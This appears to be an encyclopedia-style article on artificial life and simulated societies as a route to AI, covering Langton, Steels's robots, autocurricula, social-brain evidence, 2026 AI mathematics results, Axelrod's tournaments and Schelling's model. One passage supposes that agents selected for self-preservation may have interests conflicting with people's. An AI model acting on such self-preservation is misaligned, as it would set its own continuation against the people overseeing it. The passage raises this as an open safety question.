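# Simulated societies and artificial life as a route to artificial intelligence

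## What the social and artificial-life route to AI is

Artificial life is the study of life by building it in software, robots or chemistry. The field got its name and held its first meeting in the late 1980s. Within a few years, some of its members were arguing that it also offered a way to build artificial intelligence (AI). If many simple creatures competed, cooperated, learned and reproduced in a shared world, they argued, intelligence should develop among them as it did among animals. Others added that the creatures would need a society, because individual minds develop through interaction with other minds. The companies that lead AI today instead train one very large model on text that people have written.

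In this literature, an agent is a program or robot that senses its surroundings and acts on them. In *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, Pattie Maes calls an agent autonomous if it tries to satisfy goals or motivations in a changing, unpredictable world, and adaptive if it gets better at this with experience. A multi-agent simulation is a computer model in which many agents act in one shared world. Such models often show emergence, a pattern in the whole system that nobody programmed any single agent to produce.

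Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics programmer, simulated a flock of birds by giving each "boid" only a few instructions: look out for obstacles, don't bump into your neighbour, and don't stray too far away. The boids then flew as a flock along a route he had set. The captions to Langton's report in the *Whole Earth Review* (1988) describe unscripted behaviour in one run: the flock divided to pass a pillar, and one boid flew into it, fluttered for a moment and struggled along behind.

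### Langton and "life as it could be"

Reynolds showed the boids at the workshop that founded the field. Christopher Langton, a computer scientist, organised it at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico from 21 to 25 September 1987. He announced it on an internet newsgroup that August, listing the biologist Richard Dawkins and the computer scientist John Holland among those coming and offering a $100 prize for the most lifelike system in software, hardware or "wetware". About 160 people came, including anthropologists and physicists.

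Langton's case for artificial life began with a problem in biology. All known life shares one chemistry and one ancestry, so biologists cannot tell which of its properties are essential to life and which are accidents of history on Earth. More examples would help, but biologists are unlikely to find alien life to study, so Langton, in *Artificial Life*, proposed creating new forms of life. Biologists could then study "life-as-it-could-be" alongside life as we know it. The proposal assumes that life lies in how matter is organised, and that the same organisation in another medium would be just as alive.

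The premise had a precedent in the work of the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s what logical organisation would let a machine reproduce itself. He imagined a machine floating on a pond among loose parts, which it could assemble into any machine whose description it was given. If given its own description, it would build itself, but the offspring would have no description to work from and could not reproduce. So von Neumann added a device that copies the description and attaches the copy to the offspring. The description thus serves both as instructions to carry out and as data to copy, and Langton points out that DNA turned out to do the same. Von Neumann later recast the design as a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell takes its next state from its own state and its neighbours' states, using a table of rules shared by all cells.

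Von Neumann's result is impressive, but he acknowledged that treating self-reproduction as pure logic leaves unexplained how the parts come to exist in real matter, which he thought might be the more important half of the problem. Much the same concern applies to simulated societies, whose designers also choose what to leave out.

Langton reported that the most lifelike demonstrations at the workshop were all built from the bottom up, with simple entities following local rules and no rule governing the whole. Systems with global rules looked rigid by comparison. Lifelikeness was judged informally. Langton wrote that the field's equivalent of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if it can be mistaken for a person in conversation, came down to recognising life on sight, and that many of the bottom-up models drew spontaneous applause. Applause is evidence that a model resembles life, but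 it is weak evidence that the model can do what a living creature does. Claims about intelligence in simulated worlds have the same weakness wherever they depend on an observer's impression.

Participants at Los Alamos also noticed that evolution is predictable when a designer fixes the environment in advance. Langton concluded that the standard of fitness, which decides which organisms survive, must emerge from interactions within the system. Evolution has to meet this condition to produce a mind and not only a solution to a problem the designer had already posed.

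Langton also argued that AI researchers had not known how natural intelligence works, so they adopted the one other known source of complex behaviour, the serial computer program, and with it the idea of a central controller. Most of nature has no such controller. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar criticism in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), arguing that the design of computers had shaped AI's models of thought and that intelligence in biological systems was completely different.

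### From making life to making intelligence

Brooks and Luc Steels, who ran an AI laboratory in Brussels, were largely responsible for the step from artificial life to artificial intelligence. Steels's *The artificial life roots of artificial intelligence* (1994) described an "Artificial Life route toward AI" that would succeed if it produced physical agents that can maximise their own self-preservation while the world around them changes. This standard is unusual in AI because it depends on survival rather than on performing a task such as winning at chess or translating text.

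The name became established with *The Artificial Life Route to Artificial Intelligence* (edited by Steels and Brooks, 1995), which grew out of a meeting of AI researchers and biologists. They met to discuss whether a new paradigm for AI was forming, and some contributors criticised the work done up to then.

Steels and David McFarland, an Oxford specialist in animal behaviour, had started building such agents around 1990. The robots, which Steels describes in *Intelligence with Representation*, were Lego vehicles with a battery, touch and light sensors and a charging rod. They moved about an arena with one charging station. Each ran several simple behaviours at the same time, such as driving forward, backing off from obstacles and turning towards light, without a map or a central program to choose among them. A robot low on charge steered for the lamp on the station, usually hit its side,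 bounced off and slid in after another try or two.

In an arena like this, a robot gains nothing by leaving the charger. Steels and McFarland therefore added competitors, boxes with lamps inside that drained energy from the system. When a robot pushed against a box, the lamp dimmed and more energy flowed to the station. The robots did this without a routine for pushing boxes. A box's infrared light attracted the robot, contact made it retreat, and the light attracted it again, so it kept bumping the box until the light faded.

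The experiment became a social one when two robots shared the arena. Each robot had a number that set how eagerly it sought out boxes. The number went down a little if the robot had a full battery and energy remained in the station, and went up if the robot ran short. In some runs the robots ended up sharing the work equally, as one would expect, but in others one did twice as much as the other. This happened when robot A worked slightly less by chance, which left less energy for robot B. B then worked harder, and the extra energy let A work even less.

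This is a clear case of emergence, since no rule specified the small social inequality that arose. But each robot learned very little, adjusting one number in a world where Steels and McFarland had designed every incentive. Steels had much larger ambitions. In *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems* (1995), he hoped to see altruism, language and social strata arise, among other things, and reported that he had set up the arena so that no robot could survive alone. He later conceded that the approach had yielded no very convincing results on tasks that require concepts and representations, such as conversing in natural language or remembering past events. He did not give up on the route, but came to think that language, developed within a population of robots, might be what was missing.

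### The call for a social setting

By the mid-1990s, AI researchers commonly called an agent "situated" if its behaviour arose from close interaction with its surroundings. Brooks's mobile robots were situated in a physical world. From about that time, as Lindblom and Ziemke recount in *Social Situatedness*, a number of researchers argued that an intelligent machine might also need a social world, and something like a childhood in it. The idea goes back much further, to the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, though few of these researchers cited him.

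In *Getting to know each other* (1995), Kerstin Dautenhahn, who worked on robots and cybernetics, proposed studying robot societies whose members would form relationships with one another as individuals, and suggested starting with imitation. In *The Contribution of Society to the Construction of Individual Intelligence* (1998), she and Bruce Edmonds, who studied simulated societies, argued more generally that society is a crucial factor in building an individual's intelligence, and that a machine needs a social situation much as a robot needs a physical one. Edmonds also predicted that a machine able to pass the Turing test would need long training among people.

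Edmonds's *Capturing Social Embeddedness* (1999) gives a definition that modellers can use. An agent is socially embedded to the extent that a model of its behaviour has to include the whole society around it. A trader who buys on rumours about what other traders will do would be highly embedded, and a thermostat on a wall hardly at all. In a slightly wider sense, social embedding means that an agent depends on lasting interaction with others for what it knows and wants.

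Projects differed in whether the society was human or artificial. Brooks's Cog and Hideki Kozima's Infanoid were humanoid torsos meant to develop through long contact with human caregivers. Other researchers, including Dautenhahn, had robots or simulated agents learn by imitating one another. The second approach is closer to artificial life, because what the agents learn has to come mainly from the agents themselves.

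### Three aims that share one method

A program full of interacting agents may serve quite different purposes, and people who write about the field often run them together.

Social scientists build simulated societies to explain human ones. The first social-science doctoral thesis based on computer simulation came only about five years after the first programmable computer started work, according to *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025). An early argument for the method, made by the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum in 1963, was that a verbal theory can skip over a necessary mechanism, but a program missing one will not run. A simulated society succeeds as an explanation if simple assumptions about individuals reproduce a pattern that real societies show, so its agents need not be intelligent.

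Artificial life in Langton's sense aims to explain life. Mark Bedau, in *Artificial life*, describes the goal as understanding the essential general properties of living systems by synthesising lifelike behaviour. A good result is a principle, such as one about how complexity evolves, and it doesn't require any agent to be clever.

Simulated worlds compete with other kinds of AI only when the aim is to build intelligence. Steels and Maes held this aim, and Lana Sinapayen stated it in its strongest form in *The Gradient* (2019), claiming that if we build artificial life and apply evolution to it properly, intelligent systems must follow. In her opinion, there can be no AI without artificial life first. A realistic flock or a plausible market does not serve this aim unless the agents themselves become capable, so success with one of the other aims is weak evidence that this one can be achieved.

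The purposes also place conflicting demands on a designer. Edmonds (1998), in *Social Embeddedness and Agent Development*, observed that engineers want to prevent unpredictable emergent behaviour in their agents, while social simulators build agents in order to study it. He concluded that truly social agents will fit badly with engineering methods. Anyone who hopes to develop an intelligence in a simulated society and then use it for practical tasks faces the same difficulty.

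### The rival: one model, trained on human text

The AI that Langton and Brooks attacked was mostly symbolic, meaning that programmers wrote out rules and representations by hand. Learning from data displaced it. A language model is a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable connections. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, then tune it with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward signal. Such methods are scale-driven, meaning that they improve mainly because developers give general learning algorithms more data and computing power.

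As of late 2026, systems built this way often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies. No system developed in a simulated society comes close to this. In 2019, Sinapayen thought she saw the first signs of another "AI winter", a collapse of confidence and funding, but it did not happen.

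*Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife* (2024) traces deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to the same life-inspired camp as artificial life. The two routes differ more sharply in where an agent's abilities come from. A language model gets its abilities from human society indirectly, through what people have written, while agents on the artificial-life route are supposed to develop theirs through their own social life.

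Recent work has blurred even that distinction, because artificial-life researchers now build with language models. *OpenLife* (2026), for example, presents language-model agents that keep a changing memory and run continuously in the open world with limited resources. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) notes that such systems reverse the classic approach, since their basic units are already complex, and describes them as a complement to simple agents and simple rules. They may be useful for studying social behaviour, but they cannot show that social life produces intelligence, because their agents start with most of human culture already in them.

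One route to AI is clearly ahead in capability, and data and computing power have much to do with that. Two questions about socially formed agents remain. One is whether they would understand the world differently. Steels complained that the symbols in many AI systems lack grounding, a link between a symbol and what it stands for in the agent's own experience, so people have to supply the meaning. His robots had the opposite problem, because they needed the charging station but had no word for it. An agent that needed the station and had worked out a word for it with other agents might mean something by that word that a system trained on text does not.

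The other question is whether such agents would be safer or more dangerous, and the founding standard of success seems to be a reason for concern. *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife* argues that AI has so far consisted overwhelmingly of tools with no motives of their own, so the people who use them may be to blame for the risks. An agent selected for self-preservation differs from these tools because it has something to lose, and its interests may conflict with ours. But an agent that cannot survive alone has a reason to cooperate with others, perhaps including people. Both possibilities concern alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. The evidence on both questions comes from theory, societies with hand-written rules, experiments on evolution and language, populations trained by reinforcement learning, the approach's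 historical competition with scaling, and groups of language-model agents in simulations and on live networks.

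## The theoretical case that intelligence needs a society

The early calls for a social setting drew mainly on psychology and robotics. A later version of the case starts from data. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2023), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that AI systems have become good at absorbing data and that a shortage of new data will increasingly hold them back. Societies, in their view, are where new data comes from. The argument runs roughly as follows:

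1. What a learning system can learn depends on how much data it has and how varied the data is.
2. A fixed dataset runs out, however large it is.
3. An agent that acts can produce its own data, but a lone agent in a small, unchanging world soon repeats itself and stops producing anything new.
4. Other agents that are also learning keep changing the world, so each agent keeps meeting new situations.
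5. A society of agents can therefore sustain compounding innovation, in which each new behaviour creates the conditions for the next.

To show that a program can learn only so much from a fixed dataset, they imagine one that has learned everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics. The program could not have predicted the result. Their claim about lone agents rests on a limit of reinforcement learning, which can only refine behaviour the agent already produces occasionally. The agent will almost never stumble on a useful behaviour that is long and complicated. Designers can reward curiosity, but they then have to decide how much the agent explores and in which direction.

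The conclusion is only that a society *can* supply endless novelty. Showing that intelligence needs a society would also require showing that nothing else can supply that novelty, and most of the disagreement is about this step.

### How agents set problems for one another

The claim that other agents keep the world changing comes from an earlier DeepMind paper, *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). It describes a hypothetical game in which one person places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places white stones in turn, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for millennia.

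To make agents more intelligent, AI researchers had to keep building new environments, which is about as laborious as designing video games. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem" and suggest that living things solved it by becoming one another's environment. They call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

A player learns a strategy that beats its opponent's current play, along with the moves needed to carry it out. The opponent then learns a counter-strategy, which makes the first player's strategy less valuable. The first player still does whatever works best, but that has changed, so it ends up in situations it had no earlier reason to enter. When it finds a new strategy that works, the opponent has to respond again. Neither player sets aside any effort for exploring. Leibo and colleagues call this process "exploration by exploitation".

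The two players also improve at about the same rate, so the problems they face remain solvable. A beginner program that trained only against a grandmaster would lose every game and never receive a reward to learn from, but it wins about half its games against a copy of itself. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go through this kind of self-play, rediscovered several standard sequences that human experts use and later replaced some of them with new variations.

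Cooperation can create problems too. In a shared fishery, each person gains by catching a little more, and the stock collapses if everyone does. A group can escape this social dilemma by punishing people who overfish. But punishing burdens whoever does it, so each member would rather leave it to someone else, which is a second social dilemma. If the group hires guards, someone has to watch them. Leibo and colleagues suspect that such dilemmas never run out, and that societies build more elaborate institutions as they deal with them.

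The sequence does not necessarily lead to progress, however. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one and loses to another, so a population can cycle through the same strategies forever. Learning programs can do the same if they forget how to beat earlier strategies. Other animals also live among competitors but have not developed anything like human technology, so an autocurriculum alone cannot explain human intelligence. Leibo and colleagues recognise this and add a second factor, the unusually long cultural memory of humans. In their account, competition produces innovations, and people copy the good ones, which lets the population grow. A larger population competes harder and is also less likely to lose a skill because the only person who had it died. The theory therefore requires both competitors and a store of past discoveries, such as a library.

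### Three kinds of social structure

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues identify three kinds of social structure that might drive compounding innovation. The simplest is collective living, in which agents affect one another merely by being in the same place. As cheetahs evolved to run faster, their prey came under pressure to do the same, which put further pressure on the cheetahs. Such arms races have produced increasingly complex skills in simulations, including games of hide-and-seek, but they tend to stall. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, highly skilled players end up with a small set of strategies, each of which beats one and loses to another.

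A second driver of intelligence is social relationships, in which it matters who the other agent is. Male chimpanzees groom one another to form and maintain coalitions, which affect rank and mating. An animal that remembers favours can trade them, which makes it worthwhile to cheat, to detect cheats and to avoid detection. Relationships also let animals learn from one another. But copying is easier than inventing, so a group may fill with imitators until there is little new to imitate.

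The third driver, the major evolutionary transition, occurs when formerly independent units combine into a larger individual that natural selection can act on as a whole. Multicellular bodies evolved from single cells in this way. A body controls the signals its cells receive so that they specialise, compete in useful ways and die when damaged. Cancer occurs when some cells escape that control. Building intelligence through such a transition is difficult because the parts usually become simpler. Clever parts are harder to control, and worker castes in some insect societies have evolved smaller brains.

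Human culture appears to be an exception. Language lets groups coordinate through norms, reputations and institutions, while their members remain intelligent and can belong to several groups at once. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think this is how human innovation began to compound.

They do not claim that anyone has reproduced it in software. They write that multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation" and that each of the three drivers has had only partial success when researchers tried it separately. They propose combining the drivers, letting some parts emerge by themselves and engineering others. This is a reasonable research plan, but it is a conjecture, because the combination might also have only partial success.

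### Clune's alternative: generate the worlds as well

Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, took evolution as his model but doubted that rivalry among agents would be enough. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasted two ways of reaching general AI, meaning AI about as smart as a human or smarter. In what he called the manual approach, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and eventually assemble them. An AI-generating algorithm would learn as much of this as possible by itself. It would rest on three pillars:

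- searching automatically for the architecture of the neural network, meaning how its parts connect;
- learning the learning algorithm, so that agents get better at picking up new tasks;
- generating the environments in which the agents learn, in an order that suits their current abilities.

Clune considered the third pillar the hardest and the least studied. Rewarding an algorithm for producing more intelligent agents isn't enough, because that measure gives no guidance at the start. Nobody could breed bacteria into humans by selecting those that did best on IQ tests, an example he borrowed from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman.

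He still thought this path was more likely than the manual one to succeed first, though he was very uncertain. Learned systems had repeatedly overtaken hand-designed ones, most clearly in computer vision. An AI-generating algorithm could also use more computing power as it became available, and small teams could start on it at once, whereas assembling dozens of building blocks might take an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. Evolution had already produced the human mind, which showed that this general kind of approach can work, although it took an enormous amount of computation.

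Clune's explanation of why earlier attempts failed poses a problem for the social argument. He argued that simulated arms races had not produced an explosion of complexity because the non-living part of their worlds never changed. Agents that play Go against each other have a society, but however long they play, they will not learn to drive or write poetry, because the board limits what they can learn. Clune therefore preferred to have an algorithm optimise the environments directly. If that works, a program that invents worlds would supply the endless novelty, and a single learner might be able to use it.

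Language models, which have since become the leading approach, do not fit neatly into either of Clune's categories. People designed their architecture, but the models learned most of their abilities, and no algorithm had to generate the material they learned from.

### What animal brains show

Some support for the social theory comes from biology. According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, animals in lasting groups benefit from predicting and manipulating one another. Each gain in cleverness makes an animal harder for the others to predict, so the pressure to become cleverer keeps rising until the drawbacks of a large brain stop it. The social brain hypothesis is closely related, and many writers use the two names interchangeably. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017), Robin Dunbar and Susanne Shultz insist on a stricter version, in which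 animals solve an ecological problem by living in close-knit groups and need large brains to hold the groups together.

The broadest evidence favours some link between social life and cognition. Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*, combined 584 results from 103 studies covering 17 orders of animals. They found support for the hypothesis in comparisons between species, within species and during individual development, whether the studies measured brains or performance on cognitive tests.

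In *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025) avoided some of the problems of comparing distant species by comparing two wild populations of one cichlid fish in Lake Tanganyika. The fish live in empty shells. Where shells lay close together, a fish had about six neighbours within half a metre and interacted with others almost seven times as often as fish on open sand. Brains in the crowded population were about 17% larger for a fish of average size, although both populations fed at similar rates. But the study compared only two sites, so some other difference between them could be responsible. Fish brains also change a good deal with experience, so the gap may not have evolved.

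Among primates, whether social life appears to drive brain size depends heavily on the analysis. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (2022), Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues studied 128 species and found that brains became larger relative to body size after shifts to more complex social systems, and smaller after shifts to eating leaves. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation in brain size that body size did not. Group size had a slightly negative effect, whereas a simple version of the social brain hypothesis predicts a positive one.

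Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, tested every combination of six common predictors of brain size on 40 primate species. The number of females in a group predicted the size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, in all 32 models that included it, but failed to predict the size of the whole brain in 28 of 32. They also recalculated "Dunbar's number", the group size that human brains are said to suit, usually given as about 150. Their estimate was 22, with a margin of error from almost zero to more than 300 million. They concluded that the data did not justify singling out any one explanation.

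Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are the clearest counterexample to the idea that large brains require a social life. They have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates relative to body size, yet most live short, largely solitary lives. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species and linked larger brains to shallow water and the seafloor, where food is richer and the surroundings more complex, but found no link to measures of sociality.

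So social life is probably one of several pressures that can favour large brains, and a species can evolve a large brain without it. This does not refute the argument about compounding innovation, because octopuses do not build on the discoveries of earlier generations, and brain size is a crude measure of intelligence. The mathematical model that Basava and colleagues set out to test gives a more specific reason for caution. In its simulations, most conditions favoured animals that learn by themselves, some favoured social learning, and only a narrow set led to the runaway dependence on culture found in humans. If the model is right, simply putting learning agents together is unlikely to produce such a culture.

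### Can one model do without a society of its own?

Any version of the theory has to account for how much language models already learn from the products of human social life through text. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues accept this, and describe human cultural evolution as the process that generated the data for the most capable algorithms. They worry that models may use up human writing faster than people produce it. Training a model naively on its own output makes matters worse, because unusual material gradually drops out and each generation learns from a narrower sample.

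One way around this is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A model makes many attempts at a programming or mathematics problem, a checker runs the code or verifies the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The successful attempts are new data that no person wrote. The checker also guards against much of the decay, because a wrong answer gets no reward, however plausible it looks.

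This shows that the premise about lone agents applies only to worlds that are both small and unchanging. Mathematics does not change, but no learner will exhaust it. However, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so somebody must supply problems of suitable difficulty, which is the problem problem again. Many activities also have no reliable checker. According to OpenAI's summary of a March 2026 conversation, the mathematician Terence Tao and OpenAI's Mark Chen thought that AI was especially useful where verification is strong, and that research at the frontier still depended on human judgment and the careful choice of goals.

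### The mathematical results of 2026 as a test

A much harder test of whether a single model could produce something new came two months later, in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The best arrangement known until then, based on a square grid, gives about *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model showed that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n* to the power 1 + δ such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

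The grid construction uses a simple extension of the whole numbers, which the model replaced with much richer number systems. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports Sawin explaining that the obvious generalisation, taking ever larger pieces of one richer system, only gives Erdős's bound again. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer system at each step. OpenAI (2026) described it as a general-purpose reasoning model, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem.

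The October result was broader. The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, holds roughly that waves can focus very intensely only for short periods. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension, and the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to point in all directions. Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) recounts the five decades of human work behind the three-dimensional case alone. OpenAI had the new proof on 18 October and a computer-checked version the next day. The key step was constructing a new auxiliary equation, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026).

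These results are strong evidence against the claim that a learner needs a society to produce something new. The model behind the May result was trained without competing or cooperating agents, and it found a construction that specialists had missed for 80 years. The results also weaken the premise that a fixed dataset runs out, at least as a practical concern, because existing mathematics evidently had important consequences that nobody had drawn. After OpenAI announced ten more results that summer, people found that other models could prove at least one of them when asked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, called this a "proofs overhang" and observed that often the only obstacle had been asking the right question.

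A defender of the social theory can reply that society was involved at every stage. Erdős posed the problem, and generations of number theorists built the tools. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, one of nine who checked and commented on the May proof, said that to find it, a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, bet that Erdős was wrong, think of translating his construction into other number systems, and master a specialised theory. He credited the model with superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Those techniques are the cultural memory that Leibo and colleagues thought humans needed.

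The reply is correct in that sense, but it leaves little of the practical case for simulated societies. If a model can acquire the products of human social life by reading, developers have much less reason to build a second society from scratch.

The defender has a stronger argument about compounding, because solving a famous problem is one innovation and the theory concerns a process in which each innovation leads to the next. There are signs of compounding too. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that the May disproof had already inspired further work. So far, however, the process has depended on a human community that reads the proofs, judges which matter and chooses what to try next.

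Other groups can even influence which problems researchers choose. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the company's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The work began in September, after researchers heard rumours that two other great problems had been solved, and it used roughly 10,000 agents. The rivalry between research groups looks very much like an autocurriculum. The 10,000 agents are weaker evidence, because many agents can divide up a search without forming relationships, competing or passing on a culture.

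A fairer test would compare a single model that has a checker and a library of its past results with a population of models that compete and teach one another. Both would get the same computing power, and people would stop supplying them with problems. If the social theory is right, the single model would run out of worthwhile things to do first.

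## Simulated societies with hand-written rules

Nobody could have run a test like that on the early simulated societies, because their agents generally did not learn. A programmer decided in advance how each agent would respond to any situation, then watched what many of them did together. Social scientists call such a program an agent-based model. Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, lists the usual features: the agents differ from one another, no central controller directs them, they occupy some kind of space, and they follow simple rules using local information.

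The program first places the agents, often at random. At each step, every agent checks its surroundings and acts according to its rules, which changes the surroundings of the others. After many steps, the researcher measures something about the whole population, such as how wealth is distributed, and then runs the program again with a different random start or a changed rule.

### Axelrod's tournaments

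Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod used simple programs to study cooperation. The programs played the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Repeating the game changes this, because each player can then reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

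Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the game to submit programs, and 14 did. Each program played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with the highest total score. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

Suppose tit-for-tat plays ten rounds against a program that always defects. In the first round, tit-for-tat cooperates and gets 0 points while the defector gets 5. Both defect in the remaining nine rounds and get 1 point each time, so the defector wins by 14 to 9. When tit-for-tat plays a copy of itself, both cooperate in every round.

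| Ten-round match | Score of the first | Score of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat against a defector | 9 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 |
| Defector against defector | 10 | 10 |

In a tournament where two tit-for-tat players and two defectors all play each other once, each tit-for-tat player gets 30 + 9 + 9 = 48 points, and each defector gets 14 + 14 + 10 = 38. Tit-for-tat loses to both defectors and beats nobody, yet it finishes well ahead because the defectors do so badly against each other. It can never outscore an opponent, since it never defects more often than the opponent does. A program could lose every match against other programs and still win the tournament, as long as it scored enough against its own copies.

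How well tit-for-tat does depends on who else is playing. A single tit-for-tat player among three defectors gets 27 points to their 34 and finishes last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an evolutionary version of the game, in which players with higher scores reproduce faster. If a fraction *p* of a large population plays tit-for-tat, the rest always defect, and opponents meet at random for ten rounds, tit-for-tat averages 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) and defection averages 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*). Tit-for-tat does better once *p* exceeds 1/17, or about 6%, so a small group of cooperators can take over a population of defectors but a lone cooperator cannot.

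In the real tournament, too, tit-for-tat finished first without winning a single pairing. It averaged 504 points, against 500 for the runner-up, according to the scores reprinted in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015). The program that won the most pairings, 12, came eleventh with an average of 328.

Axelrod then published his analysis and held a larger tournament, with 63 programs and matches of unpredictable length. Tit-for-tat won again. He thought it succeeded because it was "nice" (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, forgiving, and easy for other players to understand. Many readers took this as general advice on how to behave.

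Later work found that the advice depended on the conditions. When Rapoport and colleagues split the original programs into three groups in every possible way and sent the group winners to a final, tit-for-tat won only 11% of the time and another nice program won 30%. Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving 1980s code running again and played the larger tournament 25,000 times (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, 2025). Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, helped by the many entrants who knew it had won before and had written programs that cooperated well with it. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports 50,000 repetitions of a large tournament with newer strategies, and tit-for-tat won none of them.

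Tit-for-tat also works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident in round four. The other retaliates in round five, while the first goes back to cooperating. The first then retaliates in round six, and they keep taking turns defecting. After ten rounds they have 29 and 24 points instead of 30 each, and from the mistake onwards they average about 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident can restore cooperation, but it can also leave both players defecting for 1 point a round until another accident.

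Knight and colleagues gave every move in the larger tournament a 1% chance of being flipped. Tit-for-tat fell out of the top ten, and the average rate of cooperation dropped from 75% to 65%. One program that finished above it, written by Otto Borufsen for the original contest, behaves much like tit-for-tat but has extra rules for breaking out of alternating defections. Programs that pursue only their own score can therefore sustain cooperation if they meet repeatedly and enough of the others reciprocate, but when mistakes happen they also need a way to restore it.

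### Schelling's segregation model

In Axelrod's game, the players' incentives explain why they might end up with a result neither wants. The economist Thomas Schelling had earlier found a bad collective result that is harder to trace to what individuals want. His *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) describes experiments he did by hand, which a reader can repeat with pennies, nickels and a sheet of paper.

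Schelling scattered 138 counters of two kinds, standing for black and white residents, over a board of 208 squares. A resident was content if at least half of the neighbours in the eight surrounding squares were of the same kind. Otherwise the resident moved to the nearest empty square where that was true. Each move could make other residents discontented, and they would then move too. Schelling continued until everyone was content.

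At the start, 43 counters were discontented, and on average about half of a counter's neighbours were of its own kind. By the end of one run, that average had risen to about four-fifths, and the share of counters with no neighbours of the other kind had risen from about 10% to 40%. When Schelling moved the counters in a different order from the same start, that share reached two-thirds. An evenly mixed pattern, such as a checkerboard, would have satisfied every counter without this separation.

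The amount of segregation depended heavily on the strength of the preference. When the rule required only about a third of a counter's neighbours to be like it, counters had on average fewer than 1.5 similar neighbours for each different one. When the rule required half, the ratio was more than four to one. Even that rule allowed an even mix, which shows that judging the safety of a population by examining its members one at a time can mislead.

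The model is much less informative about why real cities are segregated. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and acknowledged that both might matter more than the individual choices he studied. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation arose in the United States.

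### Sugarscape

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell tried to grow a whole society in one program. Epstein and Axtell's *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996) describes Sugarscape, a grid on which agents gather sugar, which they need to survive. *Simulation of emergence in artificial societies* (2021) sets out rules for a simple version:

1. An agent looks as far as its vision allows and moves to the square with the most sugar.
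2. It takes all the sugar there and adds it to its store.
3. It burns a fixed amount, set by its metabolism.
4. It dies if its store runs out or it reaches its maximum age, and a new agent with random traits appears somewhere on the grid.
5. Sugar grows back by one unit per step until the square is full.

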